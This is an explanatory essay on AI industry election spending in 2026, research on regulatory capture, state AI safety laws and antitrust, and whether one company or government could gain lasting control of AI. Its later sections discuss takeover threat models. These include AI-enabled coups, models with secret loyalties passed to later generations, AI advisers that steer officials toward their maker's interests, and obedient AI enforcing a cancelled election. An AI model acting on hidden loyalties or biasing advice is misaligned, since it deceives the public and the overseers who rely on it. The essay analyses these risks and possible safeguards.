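Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Other large donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, as well as Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir.

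Leading the Future says it supports regulating AI but thinks Congress should take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). One reasonable argument for this is that a developer selling the same model everywhere could otherwise face fifty different sets of rules. But if Congress overrode the state laws without passing comparable ones, developers would have fewer duties than before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to block state AI rules for several years.

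A competing network, Public First, began a few months later and supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic itself has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. That condition may have a limited effect, because the nonprofit could use Anthropic's gift for its other work and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

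Some smaller groups also want stricter rules. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, funds one called You Can Push Back. Another, the Guardrails Alliance, describes itself as a group of workers and activists.

Public First spent more than the rival network in the year's most expensive election contest over AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, was therefore wrong about election spending when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". But both networks depend on people with a financial stake in the industry. Voters who want policies that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI's investors support have no comparable fund.

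### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He previously worked as a computer engineer at Palantir and has said he left over concerns about its work on immigration enforcement. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. The district is so heavily Democratic that the winner of the party's June 23 primary was almost certain to win the seat.

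Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, and Larsen pledged another $3.5 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Sledge's analysis of federal records puts the two networks' total at $21.3 million, about $2 million less than Stan's figures imply. By either count, the race accounted for more than 40 percent of the $50.7 million the networks spent on all the year's congressional primaries.

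Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but the seat still went to someone who supports AI safety rules. It's also hard to tell whether the group's advertising caused his defeat, because his supporters in the industry outspent his opponents by almost two to one and the attacks brought him national attention. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores thought the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

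The campaign may have had more effect on other legislators. Bores warned that it would deter them from regulating the industry, and few could expect a rival company to help pay for a $15 million defence. However, Illinois's governor signed a stricter AI law in July, the month after Bores lost. One law is weak evidence that legislators were not deterred, and nobody can count the bills they decided not to introduce.

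### The record in November 2026

After the New York primary, the AI super PACs became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The table shows some of the closer races in which AI groups spent money. Most of the sums come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

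| Race | What the AI group did | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future backed Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.1–4.8 million | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, backed Mike Rogers (Republican) | just over $1 million | Rogers lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First backed Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | $960,000 | Marques lost in November |
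| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future backed Susan Collins (Republican) | $810,000 | Collins lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future backed Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary; the Guardrails Alliance later opposed her | $509,000 for, $612,000 against | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First opposed Gabe Evans (Republican) | $600,000 | Evans lost |
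| Nebraska Senate | Public First backed Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | $263,000 | Ricketts won |

The range for South Carolina comes from two published figures, White's $4.1 million and Stan's $4.8 million. Annie Andrews, the winner there, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

The results show that AI money could not overcome a bad year for Republicans, but they don't show that the money itself lost anyone votes. Public First called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the Republican it backed in Alabama lost too. Democrats won control of Congress that night, so Republicans were losing close races whoever paid for their advertising. Voters were also angry about the data centres AI companies are building, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that this anger shaped key races. Local voters rejected data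 centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

The cryptocurrency industry suffered the largest defeat. It spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White argues that Fairshake's influence depends on legislators fearing it, and that they now have less reason to. The same is probably true of Leading the Future. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

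But a donor still has influence after its candidates lose. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, and the winners it backed in safe seats may be grateful to it. Companies can also lobby the winners they opposed. Members of the last Congress introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, and the new Congress will probably take up many of the subjects they left unsettled.

### What researchers have found about capture

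Election results show little about whether companies have turned AI policy away from the public interest. Three studies have looked for other evidence.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts from government, universities and nonprofits. In 15 of 17 interviews, the experts said companies influenced policy by shaping which problems officials worked on. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academic research in 10. Most of the experts did not believe industry had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had.

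The sample was small, and the interviewers may have prompted some answers by showing people a table of possible mechanisms before asking which ones mattered. They contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, which reduced one source of bias but left out the people who knew most about the companies' plans. The interviews took place before Leading the Future and Public First existed, so they cannot reflect the election spending.

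In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms that could help companies capture regulation and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and attempts to get around existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. Companies and officials most often justified these actions by saying that regulation stifles innovation.

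The study by Birhane and colleagues shows which tactics journalists report, but not how common capture is. A newspaper is more likely to cover a secret meeting than an uneventful one, and several articles may describe the same event. A company that relies on a doubtful interpretation of copyright law may also be breaking the law without having captured anyone. The researchers say their study does not measure the extent of capture, yet they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They may be right, but the count of 249 is not evidence of that.

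A third study tested the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. US agencies usually have to invite written comments from the public before they make a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

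Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. If companies were flooding agencies with research, their comments should have contained more of it than other people's. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information.

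The word "alone" matters because companies can give officials information in private meetings, and a company that describes its own unpublished tests in a comment may cite nothing. The study also measured what commenters sent, not what the agencies did with it. Earlier research on other industries found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules.

### The charge that companies weaken the rules

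People on both sides of the debate over AI law accuse their opponents of regulatory capture. Critics of Leading the Future say the industry is trying to remove or soften safety rules, which would be the kind of capture that weakens regulation.

The history of the state laws gives this charge some support. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors had opposed. The legislature passed a milder one, SB 53, the next year. New York's legislature approved a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied the governor, Kathy Hochul, who signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to changes. The final law sets the maximum fine for a first violation at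 $1 million, about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter rate, and does not include the ban.

The rules moved towards what much of the industry wanted. Carpenter and Moss would also ask whether the industry caused the change and whether the stricter versions were better for the public. Hochul had another reason for the changes, which was to bring New York's law closer to California's. Some people without a stake in the industry also thought SB 1047 went too far. The evidence is consistent with weakening capture but doesn't prove it.

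### The charge that safety rules protect the largest companies

Opponents of stricter rules say that the leading developers want such rules to keep out competitors, which would be entry-barrier capture. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that large companies don't need to capture the rules because they originated them.

This argument has often come from people who would benefit from weaker rules. Wei and colleagues include Andreessen Horowitz among those whose accusations of regulatory capture seem self-interested. Such self-interest is a reason to check the accusations rather than dismiss them, and the state laws provide a way to do so.

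New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that its main duties fall on frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53 uses the same revenue threshold for most of its duties but allows 15 days for most incident reports. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

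The RAISE Act is a poor way to keep out newcomers, because most of them are exempt. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a start-up with $50 million in revenue would pay nothing, while a company with $40 billion in revenue would pay the full amount.

The law's cost could matter more to a company that had just crossed the threshold than to the leaders. Five million dollars is about 1 percent of revenue for a developer with $510 million, and about 0.01 percent for one with $40 billion. But training a leading model costs far more than $5 million, so the price of computing power would still be a much bigger obstacle.

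Dean Ball, a policy researcher, raises a related concern about rules that apply to any model above a fixed technical threshold. AI improves so quickly that a threshold covering only the leading companies today may soon cover small ones too. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) favors regulating the leading companies instead of individual models. A revenue threshold comes closer to that than a technical one, though legislators would still have to update it.

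The election spending is also evidence against the idea that these laws serve the industry as a whole. Investors in leading AI companies would have had little reason to spend $8.1 million against an author of the RAISE Act if the act protected their investments. The law could still benefit Anthropic in particular. A company that already publishes safety plans and pays for outside testing loses little when the law requires both, while a less careful competitor has to change how it works. Whether this harms the public depends on whether the testing is useful.

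### Amodei's plan

Amodei has proposed much more than the state laws require. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. Under this plan, the government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

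The accusation is stronger against this plan than against the RAISE Act. If officials could stop a training run, a newcomer would need their approval when it tried to catch up. The officials would probably rely on the leading developers to explain which runs were dangerous, much as the FAA relied on Boeing. Under Stigler's theory, an industry with such influence would use it to control entry.

However, the waiting period would mostly hold back the leading companies, including Anthropic. If the leader had to wait 90 days and a company six months behind did not, the gap could shrink to three months. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose such a rule, unless it expected its rivals to face the same delay.

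Congress could keep the plan from becoming an entry barrier by applying the strictest duties only to the most capable systems and giving the regulator enough experts of its own. For now the plan is one executive's proposal and has not changed any policy, so Sacks can fairly say that it might lead to capture, but not that it already has.

### Could AI companies agree to slow down?

Some developers might prefer to slow down together rather than wait for Congress. Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026. A company that slowed down alone would risk losing customers and engineers to the others. A joint promise would reduce that risk, but it might be illegal.

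The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to produce less, courts usually find the agreement illegal without considering whether it had good effects. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to release their next models three months late, a customer could argue that this was an agreement to produce less.

A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that an industry cannot justify such a restraint by claiming that competition is dangerous. AI companies could argue that they would still compete on price and quality, and that the danger comes from the product, not from low bids. No court has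 ruled on that argument.

Ball says leading developers could do some work, such as research on controlling models and defending them against attack, more efficiently if they shared what they learned. But he warns that exchanging this information directly could break antitrust law, and suggests they go through the government or a private body it has authorised. An intermediary could pass on the details of a dangerous flaw without revealing a company's prices or release dates.

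AI companies have more freedom to ask the government for a slowdown than to agree on one among themselves. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that competitors may campaign together for a law even if they want it to harm their rivals. If Congress then imposed a waiting period, each company would be following the law rather than a private agreement. The same ruling means that antitrust law generally does not stop an industry from lobbying for rules that make it harder for new competitors to enter the market.

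Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. Supporters can argue that competition makes developers hurry, and that a law meant to protect customers should not force companies to take risks none of them wants. Opponents can answer that rivals are one of the few checks on a leading developer. Executives who met to discuss a slowdown would learn about each other's plans and might use the exemption to protect their profits.

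The telephone industry shows how such an exemption can go wrong, since the commission that reviewed mergers under the Willis-Graham Act rarely refused one. An exemption for AI would be safer if it covered only specific safety measures, required a government official to attend the meetings, and expired after a year or two unless Congress renewed it.

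## Whether these steps could give one company lasting control of AI

An AI company could absorb a rival, win over a regulator and silence a critic, and still be a long way from controlling AI. Its control would be lasting only if, for many years, nobody outside the company could replace its systems, overrule its executives or break it up. Five conditions would have to hold together:

- The company gains a large lead over other developers.
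- Its rivals cannot catch up, or it absorbs them.
- Regulators and courts do not intervene.
- Critics cannot expose the problem in time for anyone to act.
- The state neither reverses the outcome nor takes control itself.

Licence-and-hire deals, lobbying and restrictive exit agreements could help a company absorb rivals, hold off regulators and quiet its critics. But none of them would give it a large technical lead or stop a determined government.

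### Why links between the conditions matter

Nobody can measure how likely these conditions are, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If each condition has a 50 percent chance and none affects the others, the chance that all five hold is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent.

But a large lead might make the other conditions easier to meet. The company could outbid others for promising start-ups, pay for more lobbying, and tell the government that no rival was a good substitute. If gaining the lead raised the chance of each of the other four conditions to 80 percent, the chance of all five would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 20 percent.

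The result is more than six times higher, even though no single condition has to be more likely overall. If the other four each had a 20 percent chance when no company had a large lead, each would still average 50 percent overall. The whole increase comes from the conditions' tendency to hold or fail together. Someone who judges each condition separately and multiplies the probabilities could therefore badly underestimate the danger.

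A large lead could also make the other conditions less likely. It would alarm governments and competitors, who might resist harder, as states and federal prosecutors did when AT&T grew in the years before 1913. If the lead cut the chance of each other condition to 30 percent, the overall chance would fall to 0.4 percent.

The number of conditions is also partly up to the author. Splitting the one about critics into separate conditions for journalists and employees, at 50 percent each, would halve the original 3 percent without any change in the facts. The multiplication is useful for seeing what the argument depends on, mainly whether a lead in AI would weaken the other checks or trigger them.

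### How AI could strengthen the links

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argues that a company's lead could grow if AI took over AI research. The first company to automate its research might start a feedback loop in which each generation of AI helps build a better one, she writes in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

If the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival when its AI becomes able to speed up research tenfold, it will make as much progress in those three months as it used to make in 30. The rival then reaches the same point and speeds up too, so it remains three months behind, but the difference between the two companies' systems is now ten times as large. The leader can use that advantage to win customers and buy more chips.

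The advantage would shrink if the easy discoveries ran out, or if the rival had more computing power. Hadshar accepts that the feedback loop may be weak, in which case no developer could keep a big lead this way.

Size might also help the leader, because human organisations become harder to coordinate as they grow, while millions of copies of one AI system might not. A reader raised this argument, originally from the computer engineer Wei Dai, in the comments on Hadshar's post *New 80k problem profile*. Hadshar doubted that the benefits of size would keep growing, because an organisation built on a single system might be less inventive and more exposed to a shared flaw. And if many organisations had similarly powerful AI, they could all benefit from running many copies. Economies of scale could therefore reinforce an existing lead but probably not create one.

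AI could also replace employees who can now resist what a company does. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Workers can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. Boeing's engineers and OpenAI's former staff were a check on their employers because the companies needed them. A company that ran mostly on AI would have fewer people who knew what it was doing or could object.

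*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical company in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the next AI system before its release. Without oversight, they could use it for their own ends. Companies already use some models internally before releasing them, so this kind of access is realistic. It is harder to believe that a handful of people could use it to gain power over a country.

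In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar try to explain how a small group could use AI to seize power. A conventional coup fails if enough soldiers and officials refuse to take part, and AI that could do their jobs would remove that obstacle. They worry about AI systems that openly obey one leader, about a few people having sole use of the most powerful systems, and about models with secret loyalties, which appear to work normally but covertly serve the person who arranged the loyalty.

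Hadshar explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours how a chief executive might use secret loyalties. The executive would tell the company's AI to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the generation after that. If the company were far ahead, it would probably become one of the few suppliers of AI to the government and the armed forces. The executive could then take control of those systems or have them ignore certain orders. In this scenario, the company's technical lead over its rivals also lets it disable the state, and this kind of link makes the five conditions more likely to hold at the same time.

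Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives, though the examples so far are basic and easy to detect. To find such objectives, testers could look for suspicious training data and try a model in many situations. But they would need access to the model, and perhaps AI of their own that was nearly as capable. Mature democracies have almost never had a coup, which is also somewhat reassuring.

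### Hadshar's scenario

A company might not need a coup if officials relied on its models for advice. In Hadshar's scenario, a fictional company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. Chinese and other competitors are only months behind. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and AI executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

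By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and Paradox AI that would give the combined company control of 60 percent of the computing power used to train and run American AI systems. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict that blocking the merger would let China pull ahead and wreck the economy. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, most of which come from the same two companies, and get persuasive arguments that the merger serves the country, and the president's proposal quietly fails.

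By 2035 the executives could seize the council but don't need to, because their systems draft most of its proposals, evaluate the options and control what information its members see.

The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, and it depends on the government choosing to take its advice from one supplier. An official who suspected bias could ask a competitor's model the same question, but only while competitors exist. The merger would therefore remove a check on the advice as well as a rival in the market.

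This bias could arise without anyone planning it, if a company trained its model on material that presented its own interests favourably and didn't notice the effect. Officials would struggle to tell the model's biased advice from honest advice, much as BaFin could not tell Wirecard's story about extortion from a real warning.

Hadshar also argues that control could last longer than it has in the past. If AI did nearly all useful work, strikes would have little effect. Governments that got their revenue from AI companies would have less financial reason to look after voters. AI systems could also keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler died. These arguments apply to a future in which AI has replaced most workers, and they give little indication of how long a company's control would last before then.

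### How contested the AI frontier is in 2026

No company today is in anything like Apex's position. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Anthropic's model leads by 167 to 164.

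Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models from the same two companies topped the index in November. Hong also tried them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test covering 11 fields, from chip design to law, but call it bad at software engineering. A customer who disliked one company's terms could switch to the other's model and lose little.

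Customers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the scores of the best open-weight models. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at about four months.

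The gap is wider in cybersecurity. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model is comparable to closed models from six to seven months earlier. This gap matters because hacking into other people's systems is one way a company could turn a technical lead into power.

These comparisons leave out models that companies have not released, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Someone who downloads a model would still need the chips to run millions of copies of it. And a three-month gap is reassuring only at the present speed of research. If research sped up tenfold, as in the example above, three months would cover far more progress.

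Even a company with much better AI might struggle to use it to control anything else. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly and so set the pace of change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where safety is critical. On this view, competitors and lawmakers would have years to react before hospitals or armies depended on one company's models.

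The argument is less convincing for work inside an AI company. A developer can give a new model to its own researchers the same day, without waiting for a regulator or retraining a profession. When Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. But METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research in July 2026. Both findings may be right, because writing a good paper unaided is harder than speeding up a human team.

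Governments still have far more power than any AI company. They control the courts, the police and the permits for data centres, and they can arrest executives. In November 2020 Chinese regulators blocked the payments company Ant Group's public share sale two days before trading was due to start. AI companies are also not yet large enough to dwarf a state. Walmart, which has the highest revenue of any company, takes in the equivalent of about 0.6 percent of world output. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, would be less than 0.04 percent.

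Experts disagree about how long control of advanced AI will stay concentrated. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report what foreign policy specialists expected by 2035. Forty-six percent thought only a few actors would be able to develop the most advanced AI, while 54 percent expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups. But 75 percent thought companies and other nonstate actors would gain leverage over the state, and only 5 percent expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI. The respondents had no special knowledge of how AI will develop, but their answers suggest that many would count on competition among developers, and few on regulators, to prevent lasting control by one company.

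### A government might hold the power instead

A government that saw one company pulling far ahead could take it over. It might seize the company's data centres, put officials on its board or order it to work only for the military. Control of AI might then end up with a head of state rather than a chief executive. Hadshar writes in *New 80k problem profile* that researchers who worry about deliberate seizures of power disagree about which of the two is the greater danger.

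In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes how a head of state could use AI to stay in power. The leader insists that AI systems in the government and armed forces obey the leader personally rather than the law. As AI replaces civil servants, fewer people remain who could refuse an illegal order. The leader could later cancel an election, and the AI systems would carry out the decision.

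This is a strong objection to the idea that a company would keep control, but it gives little reason to worry less about concentrated power. A government could take over one dominant developer more easily than five competing ones, so a company that absorbed its rivals might help an ambitious politician take control of AI. Officials who had already learned to defer to the president would be less likely to object.

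Automated research would make a takeover easier too. If a government seized an AI company today, many of the engineers might leave for competitors, and its models would soon be out of date. A company whose AI did most of the research would lose much less when its engineers left.

The two dangers may also be hard to separate in practice. A government would need the company's models, and the company would need protection from regulators and foreign rivals. Hadshar's scenario starts with the state taking charge of AI development and ends with the executives in control. A long partnership, like the one between AT&T and the Defense Department, seems more likely than either side gaining sole control.

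### Safeguards and how they could backfire

In the linked example, halving the chance of any one condition would halve the overall chance, from about 20 percent to 10 percent. But a safeguard that makes one condition less likely can make another more likely, or move power to somebody else.

Stricter merger review, including a duty to report large licence-and-hire deals, would make it harder for a company to absorb rivals. It would not reduce a lead that a company built through its own research, and it could even protect the leader by blocking mergers between its rivals. Suppose the leader has 50 percent of a market and three rivals have 20, 15 and 15 percent. If the companies with 20 and 15 percent merged to challenge the leader, the concentration index would rise by 600 points to 3,950, and US authorities would presume the merger unlawful. They could still approve it if the companies showed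 that it would increase competition. However, that discretion lets officials trade approval for something they want from the companies.

Independent audits could warn regulators and the public earlier. An auditor with good access could report that a company was keeping a much stronger model to itself, or check a system for secret loyalties before a government bought it. But an audit that missed a secret loyalty would be worse than no audit if it led officials to trust the model. Auditors who depend on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it, and the company could learn from repeated audits what the testers look for. Giving several auditors a legal right of access would reduce these problems, though each extra auditor would give spies another place to steal a model from.

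Whistleblower protection costs little and helps critics expose a problem in time. It could backfire if an employee revealed how to get around a model's safeguards, or if a company responded by telling fewer people about its most sensitive work. The protection will also weaken as AI replaces employees, because a law against firing whistleblowers doesn't help when nobody is there to notice the wrongdoing. Hadshar notes that AI systems themselves have no good way to report it. If they did, outsiders might trick a model into disclosing secrets or making false accusations.

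Watchdogs need funding that a company cannot threaten. One possible source is a small levy on AI developers' revenue. A 0.1 percent levy would raise $40 million a year from a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, enough to support many groups the size of Encode. But whoever distributed the money could deny it to the harshest critics, and the watchdogs would gain financially from the growth of the companies they monitored. Private donations would not tie watchdogs' income to that growth, but donors may have stakes in a competitor. A fund with several independent sources and grants lasting many years would be safer than either, since no single donor or minister could close a watchdog by withdrawing support.

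Wider access to AI models could keep a leading company from pulling further ahead and give customers an alternative, depending on the kind of access. If a dominant provider only sells its model to more customers, they become more dependent on it. If customers can download the model, the company cannot cut them off, but no one can recall the copies if criminals learn to use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons. According to Mozilla, policymakers in Washington debated a ban on these downloadable "open-weight" models in 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have reduced some of these dangers but removed one of the main limits on the leading companies.

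Keeping the most dangerous capabilities in few hands could make AI safer, because fewer people could misuse them and a developer without competitors would feel less pressure to cut corners on safety. Hadshar replies that competing to become that sole developer might encourage reckless behaviour. She suggests sharing capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise giving access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. That seems better than either extreme, but somebody would have to decide which bodies to trust, and a company or a president could try to influence the choice.

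More government oversight would make it harder for a company to escape state control, but as Hadshar points out, it could also make it easier for an official to seize power. Tighter security at AI companies involves a similar trade-off, because it slows the spread of AI to competitors but makes it harder for an insider to give an AI a secret loyalty. She expects the protection against secret loyalties to outweigh the harm of slowing that spread.

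A reader of *New 80k problem profile* objected that Hadshar's list of remedies left out a ban on superintelligence until developers know how to make it safe. Hadshar answered that dangerous concentrations of power might not require superintelligence, so a ban might have to begin much earlier. The government or international body enforcing the ban would need to inspect large data centres everywhere, and a country that secretly broke it could gain the lead that the ban was meant to prevent.

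Regular public reports on who is using the most capable AI systems, and with how much computing power, would have fewer of these drawbacks. Hadshar thinks this transparency is a promising option because it could help against coups, economic dominance and the slow loss of political influence. The reports would give competitors, legislators and journalists the same information without giving any of them new power over the others. They could still alarm a rival government into speeding up its own programme, and they would be of little use if nobody checked what the company wrote.
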